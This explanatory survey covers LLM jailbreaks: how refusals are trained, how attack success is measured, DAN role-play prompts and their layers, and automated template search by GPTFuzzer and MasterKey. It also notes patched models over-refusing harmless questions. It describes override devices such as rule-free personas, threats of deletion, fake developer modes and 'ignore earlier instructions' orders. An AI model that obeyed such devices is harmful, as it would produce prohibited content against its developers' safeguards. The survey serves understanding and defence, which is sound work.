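# Nested-prompt and multi-step jailbreaks of large language models: the main attack families and their history

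## What jailbreaks are and how their success is measured

A large language model is a program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which can write things their developers do not want them to, such as instructions for building weapons, working malware, or harassment aimed at a named person. Safeguards are the measures developers use to prevent such output, and a jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that a user gives to get the output despite them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses nearly the same definition in its 2026 draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, describing them as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards".

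An attacker types text into the same box as every other user and doesn't need to break into a computer. Most attacks that use role-play or long conversations are black-box attacks, which Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey of 116 jailbreak methods, define as attacks made without access to the model's parameters or internal states. The attacker has only the model's replies to work from.

As a harmless example, suppose a newspaper offers a chat assistant that gives readers hints for its daily word puzzle. The assistant's instructions include tomorrow's solution, so that it can prepare hints, but forbid it to reveal that solution. The solution is the prohibited output, and any message or conversation that gets the assistant to reveal it is a jailbreak.

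### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model that has only been pretrained on a large body of text does not consistently refuse requests, so developers train it to do so afterwards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI does this in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. To make each example, the developers give a reasoning model a risky request, the written safety policy and an instruction to consult it. They keep the reasoning and the answer, but discard the example if a second model finds the answer unsafe. They then remove the policy from the request, so that the model being trained learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

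Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes answers, a scoring model grades them, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. For years the grade on a risky request depended on whether the model had correctly refused. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety:

r = h × s

An answer that clearly breaks the policy has s = 0 and receives no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal also receives little reward because h is low, so the model does best by giving whatever part of the answer is safe or pointing to an alternative.

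Yuan and colleagues explain the change by arguing that refusal training teaches a model to react to the intent a request appears to have. They gave OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, two requests for the same technical information. It fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. If wording alone can determine whether a model answers, attackers have a strong reason to work on the wording. One way to do this is a nested prompt, a single message that surrounds a small request with layers of fiction, role or task.

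Developers also use adversarial training, in which they attack the model and train it to refuse the attacks that succeeded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, rates this as effective but not a complete solution. Neither method is meant to delete what the model has learned. Machine "unlearning", a kind of training meant to suppress particular harmful abilities, comes closer to that, but current versions can be fragile and affect the model's other abilities in unintended ways. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, though they make mistakes in choosing what to remove.

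Further safeguards can be added around the trained model. The simplest is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator of a service places before the conversation, such as the newspaper's order about tomorrow's word. A system prompt is only more text for the model to process, so *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) groups it with safety training as a model-level defence and reserves "system-level" for defences that work independently of the model. The most common system-level defence is a filter. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Either can be a list of forbidden words or, more often now, a separate AI model trained to distinguish acceptable text from unacceptable text.

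The newspaper could install an output filter that blocks any reply containing tomorrow's word, but the filter would miss the word spelled backwards. Mazeika and colleagues point out that output filters in general have this weakness, because a jailbroken model can help the user get past them by encoding its replies. Stricter filters can also block harmless requests. Anthropic sets the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model to block some cybersecurity requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin against dangerous ones.

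Developers combine several layers of defense because each one lets some attacks through. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection of abusive accounts. Trained refusals are still improving. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Academics who attack a downloaded open-weight model are usually testing only its trained refusals, so a high success rate there is weak evidence about a commercial product that also filters inputs and outputs.

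### What the model receives with each message

A chat model seems to remember what was said earlier because it receives the earlier conversation again with each new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, describes the interface to Claude as stateless, meaning that the programmer sends the whole conversation each time, including Claude's earlier replies. OpenAI likewise tells developers to append the model's last output to the next input. Both companies can now store the conversation on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but the earlier text still counts as part of the input, and OpenAI bills for it as input on every turn.

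Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, put this in a line of notation. Call the user's message at turn t qₜ, the model's reply rₜ, and the history of all earlier messages and replies Hₜ₋₁. Then

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where M is the model and the bar means "given". No reply depends on the latest message alone.

The model therefore receives its own past replies as input. If the puzzle assistant has revealed that tomorrow's word is a kind of bird, it generates its next reply from text that includes that hint, and a reply that continues from the hint fits better than one that suddenly refuses to discuss birds. Anthropic's guide notes that a programmer may write the earlier assistant messages by hand, so the transcript does not have to be genuine.

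Nested prompts depend on the same conditioning. The scene and characters come before the request in a single message, and the model continues the whole text. The attacker writes all the context in a nested prompt, whereas the model writes a good part of it in a multi-turn attack, which is spread over several turns of a conversation (a turn is one user message and its reply). Researchers have spent several years trying to find out whether having the model write part of the context gives the attacker any additional advantage.

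### Layers, turns and rounds

The literature uses "multi-step" for three quite different things, sometimes within one paper.

"Multi-step" can mean that a single prompt contains several layers. For example, a player sends the puzzle assistant one message asking for a short story about a puzzle editor who keeps a notebook, and asks that the story quote the notebook's entry for tomorrow. The steps here are levels of fiction, with the notebook inside the story. The assistant replies once, and the attack has either worked or failed.

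The steps can be turns in one conversation. Here the player asks how the editor chooses words, then what this week's words had in common, then whether tomorrow's word continues the theme, gradually working towards the answer. Each message would seem harmless on its own. The attack depends on their order and on how each one builds on the previous reply.

It can also mean rounds of search. The player sends a message, gets a refusal, rewrites the message and tries again in a new conversation. After thirty attempts, some version works. The model's input never included the failed attempts, so the player can post the successful message online for others to use as a single prompt. In practice, a program usually runs this search, using a second language model, the attacker model, to write the messages to the target model.

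Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested both kinds of single-prompt attack. Their examples include DeepInception and PAIR, which could both fairly be called multi-step attacks but have almost nothing in common. DeepInception, a template from 2023, is a fixed text with a slot for the request. It asks for scenes nested within scenes, involves no search, and needed one reply per request. PAIR searches for a prompt by having an attacker model revise it after each failure, and the resulting prompt may have no nested layers.

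An attack can also combine different kinds of steps. Zhang and colleagues break automated multi-turn attacks into parts, one of which uses each reply to determine whether to go on to the next turn, retry the current one, go back to an earlier point or give up. Such an attack has both turns and rounds, and its messages can also be nested prompts. Saying that an attack took twenty steps is therefore almost meaningless without specifying what counts as a step.

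### Counting successes

Researchers measure an attack's performance by its attack success rate. Most commonly, this is the share of prohibited requests for which at least one reply counts as a success within the attempts allowed. An attack that succeeds on 20 of 50 requests scores 40%, whether it needed one attempt per request or a hundred. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that the name is misleading because the rate is the share of requests for which an attack worked, not the share of attacks that worked.

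Two sets of test requests are used very often. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings of text and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, contains 510 behaviours written to violate laws or widely held norms, of which 400 use only text and 110 involve an image.

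A judge determines whether a reply counts as a successful jailbreak. The judge may be a person, but most are now automatic because studies produce thousands of replies. Early automatic judges looked for stock refusal phrases and scored every reply without one as a success (Mu, 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*). By that rule, the puzzle assistant would count as jailbroken if it replied that word games are good for the memory. Later judges are classifiers trained to grade replies, or general language models given grading instructions. The StrongREJECT judge gives a refusal zero and rates any other reply on how specific and convincing it is. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and grades the answer to each.

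Apart from any mistakes they make, these judges define success differently. They may therefore differ on whether an attack has succeeded if, for example, the assistant reveals only that tomorrow's word is a bird with five letters. Of the six judges Mu compares, JailbreakRadar gives credit for indirect, incomplete or fictionalised content, while JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete answer. The difference matters more for nested prompts than for most attacks, because their output is part of a story and someone must decide how much of the story is information.

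The last ingredient is the query budget, the number of messages, retries and restarts that an attack may spend on one request. Its effect is partly plain arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60% after 90 attempts and about 98% after 392, even though the attack itself has not improved. Real attempts are seldom independent, particularly when an attacker model learns from refusals, but more attempts still raise the chance of success.

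### Why two rates rarely compare

The figure of 392 comes from a comparison in a 2023 paper that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. The paper reported success rates on a Llama 2 model of 89% for its own attack, which sampled replies under many different generation settings, and 31% for a rival called GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request. The 89% was measured by generating 392 replies to each request and taking the most promising, while the 31% was based on one reply per request. Both figures may be accurate, but because they were measured differently, they do not show which attack is stronger.

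Budgets differ like this across the field, and papers often don't state them clearly. Even within the main benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues, DeepInception had one reply per request, PAIR had up to nine and a rewriting attack had up to 25. The formula for the success rate can also vary. Mazeika and colleagues define the rate for a given behaviour as the share of test prompts that elicit it, so one success in ten prompts scores 10%. Under a rule that counts any success, the same result would be recorded as the behaviour being achieved.

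The test requests also vary between papers. "Tested on AdvBench" may mean the full set or, as with Nguyen and colleagues, 50 requests chosen to avoid duplicates. Zhang and colleagues use 159 behaviours from HarmBench. Some sets include requests that no sensible policy would forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues checked whether answering each of the ten "political activities" prompts in one large evaluation would break the relevant OpenAI policy. They found that one clearly would, seven were borderline, and two clearly would not. An answer to either of those two still counts as a successful attack, even though it does not break the policy.

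Small technical choices also affect the measured success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of the model's reply could alone change the rate by up to 30% under the older phrase-matching judges. They counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks.

Using the same judge everywhere does not fully solve the problem either. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two models are equally vulnerable, each with a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on one model and mostly false alarms on the other, the measured rates are 46% and 60%, and the second model looks less safe. Comparisons between two attacks on one model can be distorted in the same way if one attack tends to produce rambling or fanciful replies that the judge misreads.

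So success rates of 90% in one paper and 60% in another tell us very little about which attack is stronger, and the ranking can change when researchers test the attacks under the same conditions, as Nguyen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, found no single protocol that developers and outside testers apply consistently across the leading models. Comparisons within one study that use the same requests, judge and budget are much better evidence, but they are still only as reliable as the judge.

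## Hand-written role-play prompts, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users found several ways past its refusals that day. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected these methods. Some took almost no skill. Getahun (2023) reports in *Breaking ChatGPT* that users of the earliest versions could simply ask the chatbot to ignore its rules.

The easy methods soon stopped working. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, written about a week after ChatGPT's release, describes a request to switch into an unsafe "mode" that had worked on 4 December but that ChatGPT was now refusing, at least in its original wording. The programmer Simon Willison noted on 4 December that people were already calling the practice "jailbreaking". Willison distinguished it from prompt injection, which targets applications that mix their own trusted instructions with text from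 untrusted sources. A jailbreak needs no such application, because the user is trying to get around the model's own training to refuse.

### DAN and its successors

The best-known prompt of this period asked ChatGPT to play a second AI called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which did not have to obey OpenAI's rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traces it to a 22-year-old college student, Walker, who posted it on Reddit in December 2022. Walker told Getahun that it took about an hour and a half of testing. (Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits a different Reddit user, with a post of 15 December.)

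These prompts use a single layer of fiction. A player might tell the newspaper's puzzle assistant to speak as a retired puzzle editor with no obligations to the paper, and then ask the editor for tomorrow's word. The question is the same as before, but refusing to answer it would now break character.

Within days some users found that the DAN prompt no longer worked on certain questions. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the loophole. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, but its technology chief had told The Washington Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February, asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough. DAN 5.0, which appeared that month, added a game in which ChatGPT lost points whenever it dropped the character and would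 supposedly cease to exist at zero.

No user could carry out that threat. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist, told The Washington Post that it worked because the model only predicts which words are likely to come next. In most writing, a character under threat of death gives in.

The prompts gained layers because, when a version failed, users kept the persona, which had worked before, and added something to keep the model in character. They had little reason to remove anything, since pasting a long prompt takes no more effort than pasting a short one.

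In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared four versions of DAN in spring 2023, with 200 attempts for each. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, DAN 7.0 196 times, DAN 8.6 197 times and DAN 9.0 all 200 times. Liu and colleagues thought DAN 5.0, the oldest version, did poorly because OpenAI had had time to learn the pattern and block it.

That reading is plausible, but four data points are too few to support a stronger claim. The study gives the same creation date, 25 February, for versions 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6, although Getahun had already described the points game of DAN 5.0 on 12 February, so the dates probably show when someone uploaded each prompt to a collection. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a prompt's age from that of its design. DAN 9.0 may have done better because it was a stronger prompt, or only because OpenAI had not yet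 acted against it.

### Sorting the prompts

Liu and colleagues selected 78 prompt templates from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Fortune (2023) reported that the site's founder, a computer science student named Alex Albert, treated ChatGPT's refusals as puzzles to solve. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, compared results and agreed on ten patterns, grouped into three types.

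| Type | What the prompt changes | Patterns | Share of the 78 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending | The setting, while still plainly asking for an answer | Character role play, assumed responsibility, research experiment | 97.44% |
| Attention shifting | The setting and the apparent task | Text continuation, logical reasoning, program execution, translation | 6.41% |
| Privilege escalation | The rules the model supposedly runs under | Superior model, "sudo" (administrator) mode, simulated jailbreaking | 17.96% |

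The shares add up to more than 100% because one prompt can belong to several types. Only two of the 78 prompts involved no pretending, one an attention-shifting prompt and the other a privilege-escalation prompt. The other 13 of the 14 privilege-escalation prompts also set up a pretence, typically a persona with special powers. Liu and colleagues think pretending was so common because anyone can invent a character, whereas writing a prompt about administrator modes or program code takes some technical knowledge.

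The types overlap. *SoK* (Rababah, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a survey that reuses the three types, lists DAN under privilege escalation, though DAN is also a persona. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 448 prompts from forums and websites under a different scheme, with one category for simulating another AI (218 prompts) and another for other kinds of role play (141). These two categories make up 80% of the collection, and most people who wrote jailbreaks by hand in 2023 used some form of role play.

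### How often they worked

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since withdrawn the commercial models tested in these studies, so the success rates from 2023 do not describe current assistants. Most of the rates are calculated per attempt rather than per request.

Liu and colleagues wrote five questions for each of eight uses that OpenAI's policies prohibited. They put all 40 questions into all 78 templates and ran each combination five times on GPT-3.5 and five times on GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 queries. They judged the replies by hand. According to the study's tables, the prompts succeeded in 87.2% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 74.6% on GPT-4, though its text mistakenly attributes the 87.2% to GPT-4. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered the same questions 29% of the time.

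That 29% comes almost entirely from two of the eight categories, political campaigning and government decision-making, where neither model refused anything. Without them, GPT-4 answered 5% of the plain questions and 66% of those inside a jailbreak prompt. The jailbreaks therefore made a larger difference in the other six categories than in the headline figures, though they succeeded less often.

Liu and colleagues name simulated jailbreaking (93.5%) and superior model (93.3%) as the most effective patterns, and suggest that the added complexity of combining privilege escalation with pretending made them strong. However, the first figure comes from only two prompts (400 attempts) and the second from only ten prompts. Ordinary character role play, with 70 prompts, reached 87.4%. The weakest pattern, program execution, reached 69%, also with two prompts. It sometimes failed because ChatGPT explained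 the program without getting to the question, so complexity could evidently also make a prompt less effective.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) later gathered a much larger collection of 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and websites, and in open datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks and grouped these by similarity of wording into 131 "communities" of near-copies, of which 11 had nine or more members. They then tested five prompts from each of the 11 on 390 questions, five times each.

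On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average prompt succeeded in 68.5% of attempts and the best in 99.8%, compared with 41% for the questions alone. The rate for the questions alone was again high because the model freely answered some supposedly forbidden questions. On illegal activity, which the model usually refused to help with, the prompts raised success from 5.3% to 51.7%. On political lobbying, they lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6%, partly because a model playing an unrelated persona would decline a task it would otherwise have done.

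Yu and colleagues found much lower rates. They tested their prompts with 161 prohibited requests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and the average success rate ranged from 20% for prompts that dictated the form of the answer to 29% for prompts that combined strategies. They counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, so stricter judging doesn't explain the lower rates. Their prompts and requests were different, and the versions of the models may have been too.

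### Longer prompts and the patches

Shen and colleagues also measured the length of the prompts. Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), 50% longer than ordinary shared prompts, and the average rose over the year. It peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. Prompts in the oldest family, called "Basic", average 426 tokens and consist of the original DAN and its close relatives. Those in the later "Advanced" family average 934 tokens and combine a persona with a claimed developer mode, an order to disregard earlier instructions and a demand that the model always answer. Prompts in another family first set up a fictional world and then place all their other devices inside it, an early form of the multi-layer fiction that researchers later used in their own attacks.

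The evidence that the extra length got the prompts past the safeguards is weak. Across the prompts they tested, Shen and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.156 between length and success, which could easily be chance (p = 0.257). Yu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.264, and because they tested far more prompts, this was clearly distinguishable from zero (p < 0.001). The two results are compatible, and both suggest that longer prompts tend to do slightly better, with most of the variation coming from something else. Longer prompts also tend to contain a wider variety of devices, so even the slight tendency may not be due to length.

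Yu and colleagues took apart the most successful prompt in their collection, a persona prompt that worked on all three models. They changed one component at a time and tested each variant on requests for misinformation. Renaming the characters made little difference, which fits their observation that many DAN variants differed only in name and performed alike. Removing the description of the persona as free of ethical and legal limits cut the success rate by almost half, and so did removing the instruction never to refuse. Shortening these passages reduced the success rate less. The request for detailed answers affected how much harmful detail the model gave but had less influence on whether it refused. The test covered only one prompt and one kind of request, but it suggests that the prompt's success depended mostly on two components and that repetition strengthened them.

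The history of OpenAI's patches supports the same conclusion. The prompts that had an average success rate of 68.5% in March 2023 still averaged 67.1% on the June version of GPT-3.5. On the November version they fell to 10.3%, far below the 41.6% for the bare questions. With these prompts in front, the model even refused to add one and one. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had introduced a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves, regardless of the question that followed. Small changes of wording, including random misspellings, raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and an attacker usually needed fewer than ten rewrites to improve on the original. A prompt had to look new to get past this sort of safeguard. Adding another layer could achieve this, but other ways took less effort, and attackers soon used programs to mutate prompts automatically instead.

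### What it took to write one

Most of the writers were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data, 632 posted only once, while a group of 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. To test whether jailbreaking required expertise, Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people, half of whom rated themselves as knowing little about it, and asked them to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Participants could try as often as they liked but had to start a new conversation for each attempt, so the study measured single prompts.

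Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly, and none of those requests worked. Many then came up with pretexts and personas like those on the forums without having seen an example. Some presented the fake story as a way to protect people, a pretext missing from the collected prompts, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer. Self-described experts succeeded more often and in more ways, but some novices also did well. Permission to use ChatGPT as a helper made no statistically significant difference.

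One suggestion in a survey afterwards was to move step by step from an innocent question to the prohibited one, which is how a multi-turn attack works. The researchers tried this briefly and judged it less effective because the model began refusing halfway.

### Why role-play worked

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two ways safety training can fail, an explanation that later papers still start from.

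"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) calls one cause of jailbreaks competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict. The DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompt gives the model many instructions for playing a character, and a refusal would violate them. It also asks the model to begin its reply with the character's name, after which the model is more likely to continue in character than to apologize and refuse.

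The other is mismatched generalisation. General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and answer kinds of input that it has never practised refusing. The clearest example in *Jailbroken* is a request written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, with no role-play involved. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave prohibited answers to 34% of 32 test requests. GPT-3.5, which mostly could not read it, gave them to 3%. Applied to role-play, the idea would be that a model has read a lot of fiction in which characters break rules but has seen relatively few examples of refusing from inside a story.

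The evidence for competing objectives comes from changing the wording of simple attacks. When Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, it complied with 22% of the 32 requests. When they replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, the rate fell to 6%. GPT-4 complied with 25% of requests when told to avoid the usual language of refusal, and with none when those instructions were reversed. These differences amount to only five and eight answers, but they do show that the particular instruction matters, as competing objectives would predict. The persona prompt that Yu and colleagues broke into parts behaved similarly.

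The success of role-play prompts differed sharply between companies. The most popular persona prompt on Jailbreak Chat succeeded on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically to refuse harmful role-play, and the result shows that a developer could largely block such attacks. Claude refused even a harmless question inside these prompts, much as the November version of GPT-3.5 refused to do sums. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks the researchers tried worked on Claude. Safety training seems to have protected Claude against the kinds of attack it covered but not much beyond them, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

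Wei and colleagues could not look inside GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their evidence as "indirect confirmation". Others have since examined the internal states of open models. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that effective jailbreaks noticeably weaken a model's internal signal that a prompt is harmful, and that dissimilar kinds of jailbreak may share a mechanism. *JailbreakLens* (2024), which covers seven attack methods and five models, reports that jailbreak prompts move harmful requests towards the region where the model represents safe ones, and suppress components involved in refusing. These findings complicate the explanation that jailbreaks work by setting a model's aims against each other. If a persona makes a request register as less harmful, the aim of refusing may already be weakened before it competes with other aims.

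Two papers each examine one half of the account. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) concerns mismatched generalisation. It starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) traces a competition between components that continue a text and components that refuse, in two small open models. It studies attacks that get the model to carry on from an opening, and leaves role-play for later work. The competition that Wei and colleagues saw in DAN is therefore still an inference from behaviour. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls their account a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers do not yet understand well.

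## Programs that search for role-play prompts: GPTFuzzer and MasterKey

A role-play prompt that had stopped working often needed only a small change to work again. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a template that got past the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but failed against the June version until the researchers added text in front of it. (This is a different group from the Yu and colleagues who sorted 448 prompts.) Users had been making such changes by hand, but during 2023 several research groups wrote programs to make them. Later work repeatedly mentions four of these, GPTFuzzer, MasterKey, PAIR and TAP.

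### Fuzzing applied to templates

Fuzzing is a software testing method that dates from 1990. A program called a fuzzer feeds the software huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. It starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds. It picks one, changes it and runs the software on the result. If the changed input causes a crash or reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed.

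GPTFuzzer applies fuzzing to prompt templates, looking for jailbreaks instead of the crashes an ordinary fuzzer looks for. In each round it picks a template from its pool, has ChatGPT write a variation, inserts a prohibited question into the variation and sends the result to the target model. A judge model then classifies the reply as a jailbreak or not. The program adds successful variations to the pool, where they may be varied again later, and discards the rest.

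An attack on the newspaper's puzzle assistant might start with a pool containing the template about a retired puzzle editor. One round might change the editor into a lighthouse keeper who sets crosswords. If the assistant reveals tomorrow's word in response, the new template stays in the pool, and a later round might merge it with one about a time traveller.

Ordinary fuzzers change their inputs more or less at random, which would turn a prompt into nonsense, so GPTFuzzer uses a language model to rewrite its prompts. The model makes one of five kinds of change: it writes a new scenario in the same style, merges two templates, adds an opening, shortens the text or rephrases it.

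### Choosing which template to vary

As the pool grows, the program needs a rule for what to try next. If it always took the template with the best record, it would neglect those it had hardly tried. If it chose at random, it would waste queries on poor ones. Yu, Lin and colleagues start from a standard compromise called the upper confidence bound, which gives each template a score:

score = r + c·√(2 ln N / (n + 1))

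Here r is the template's average reward so far (roughly, how well its variations have worked), N is the number of rounds the search has run, n is the number of times the program has chosen this template, and c sets the weight of exploration. The second term is a bonus for rarely chosen templates that shrinks as n grows.

Suppose the search has run for 100 rounds with c = 0.5. The program has chosen seed A 40 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and seed B 5 times, with an average of 0.4.

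A: 0.6 + 0.5 × √(9.21 / 41) = 0.84

B: 0.4 + 0.5 × √(9.21 / 6) = 1.02

The program tries B next, although A has the better record. If B's average stays at 0.4, the program will try B seven times in a row before the bonus shrinks enough for A to rank first again.

Yu, Lin and colleagues worried that this rule could still keep the search within one family of templates. A template that succeeds early is chosen more often, and its variations enter the pool, so better templates elsewhere can go untried. They therefore arranged the templates in a tree, with the human-written ones at the top and each variation below its parent. The program starts at the top and moves down, taking the highest-scoring child at each level. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, with two changes. The program sometimes stops partway down, which gives older templates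 another chance, and it reduces the reward for successes far down the tree.

Tree search did slightly better than the plain score. In a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, the best template it found worked on 60% of 100 questions, compared with 55% for the plain score, 37% for random choice, and 29% for taking the templates in rotation. With only one figure per method, the five-point gap between the first two could be luck. The gap between the methods that use a score and those that don't is much larger.

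The same test compared the five kinds of change by allowing only one at a time. Merging two templates did best (47%), shortening did worst (23%), and the other three fell between 32% and 39%. This ranking can't separate the effect of length from that of novelty, because merging makes a prompt longer and busier but also unlike either original, and a safeguard trained on known prompts is less likely to detect unfamiliar text.

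### What the search added

The seeds were 77 of the templates that Liu and colleagues had collected. Before searching, Yu, Lin and colleagues tried each template on 100 prohibited questions, collecting one reply per combination. On ChatGPT, the best template worked on 99 questions, and an average of 22 of the 77 templates worked on each question. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template worked on only 20 questions, and 47 templates never worked. The researchers attribute Llama-2's greater resistance to more thorough safety training.

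The human templates left almost no room for improvement on ChatGPT, so most of the evidence about the search comes from Llama-2, where no human template had worked for 46 of the 100 questions. The program could make up to 500 queries for each of these 46. When it started from the five best human templates, it got answers to all 46, after an average of 22 queries. When it started from all 77 templates, it got answers to 43, after an average of 178 queries.

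It also succeeded on 21 of the 46 when it started only from the 47 templates that had never worked, though this took 359 queries on average. Evidently, some of the prompts that Llama-2 had refused every time could be changed into working ones. The choice of seeds still greatly affected the number of queries needed. In *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, Hsu, Su and Chen (2025) later found that the starting templates also mattered when they varied them for GPTFuzzer and two other search methods.

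In a second experiment, the program searched for templates that would work on all 100 questions. It had 50,000 queries, enough to test 500 new templates. The best one worked on 60% of the questions, compared with 20% for the best human template, and the best five together covered 87%, compared with 47% for the best five human templates. Some of this gain comes from the larger number of tries, since the best five of 500 templates will tend to beat the best five of 77 human ones even if the average template is no better. The version of the program that chose seeds at random reached 37% with its best template, so about 17 of the 40 points gained didn't depend on a rule for choosing seeds.

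### A judge inside the search

A judge's mistakes matter more in a search than in a single test, because the program stops at the first reply the judge accepts. Yu, Lin and colleagues trained their own judge from RoBERTa, a small language model, using hand-labelled ChatGPT replies to the human templates. On 1,540 replies held back from training, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 71% for keyword rules that look for stock refusals. GPT-4 reached 92% but took almost an hour and a half to grade what RoBERTa graded in 37 seconds.

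The keyword rules found only 34% of the real successes. The researchers counted a reply as a jailbreak even if it included a warning with the prohibited content, and rules that search for refusal language probably miss many such replies. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, tested keyword rules from the same source on a different set of replies. Those rules missed only 16% of the successes but counted 23% of the failures as successes. The same rules can therefore underestimate one attack's success rate and overestimate another's.

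The 96% figure comes from held-back replies to new questions, but those replies used the same 77 templates and the same target, so it is weak evidence of how well the judge handled newly written templates or Llama-2. In the test, the judge wrongly accepted 2.7% of failed replies. At that rate, a search against a model that always refused would report a false success about once in every 37 tries, well within the 500 allowed. The rate on Llama-2 was probably lower, because only about 1.2% of its replies to the human templates had registered as successes. Even so, a few of the 46 may be mistakes by the judge.

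### Transfer to other models

To find templates that worked on more models, Yu, Lin and colleagues ran the search on ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B (another open model) together, and kept only templates that succeeded at least once on all three. They tested the best five on 100 new questions and on models not used in the search. The share of questions for which at least one of the five worked was over 90% with Claude 2, about 80% with the largest Llama-2 model, and just over 60% with GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

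The best human templates came second on the commercial models, ahead of GCG, the attack that computes a string of characters from a model's internals. GPTFuzzer seems to owe much of its success to the forum prompts. Yu, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that its new templates tend to share phrases and structure with the old ones, and that the program has trouble finding a truly new kind of attack. It also leaves the question unchanged, so a filter that looks for suspicious words in the question could still catch the attack.

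The same four researchers published a version of this work as *LLM-Fuzzer* (2024). Others have since built more fuzzers for language models, including *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025), *JBFuzz* (2025) and *PAPILLON* by Gong, Li and colleagues (2025).

### MasterKey and the filters on Bard and Bing Chat

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, started from a different problem. The prompts people used on ChatGPT rarely worked on other chatbots. They combined 85 existing prompts with 20 questions from four categories that every company prohibited, and sent each combination ten times to each of four chatbots. The prompts succeeded in 21.1% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 7.1% on GPT-4, but in only 0.4% on Bard and 0.6% on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

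Earlier that year, Liu and colleagues' study, which involved some of the same researchers, had found a rate of 87% on GPT-3.5. OpenAI's updates may explain part of the fall, but Liu and colleagues had also used a different set of prompts and included two categories of question that the models never refused.

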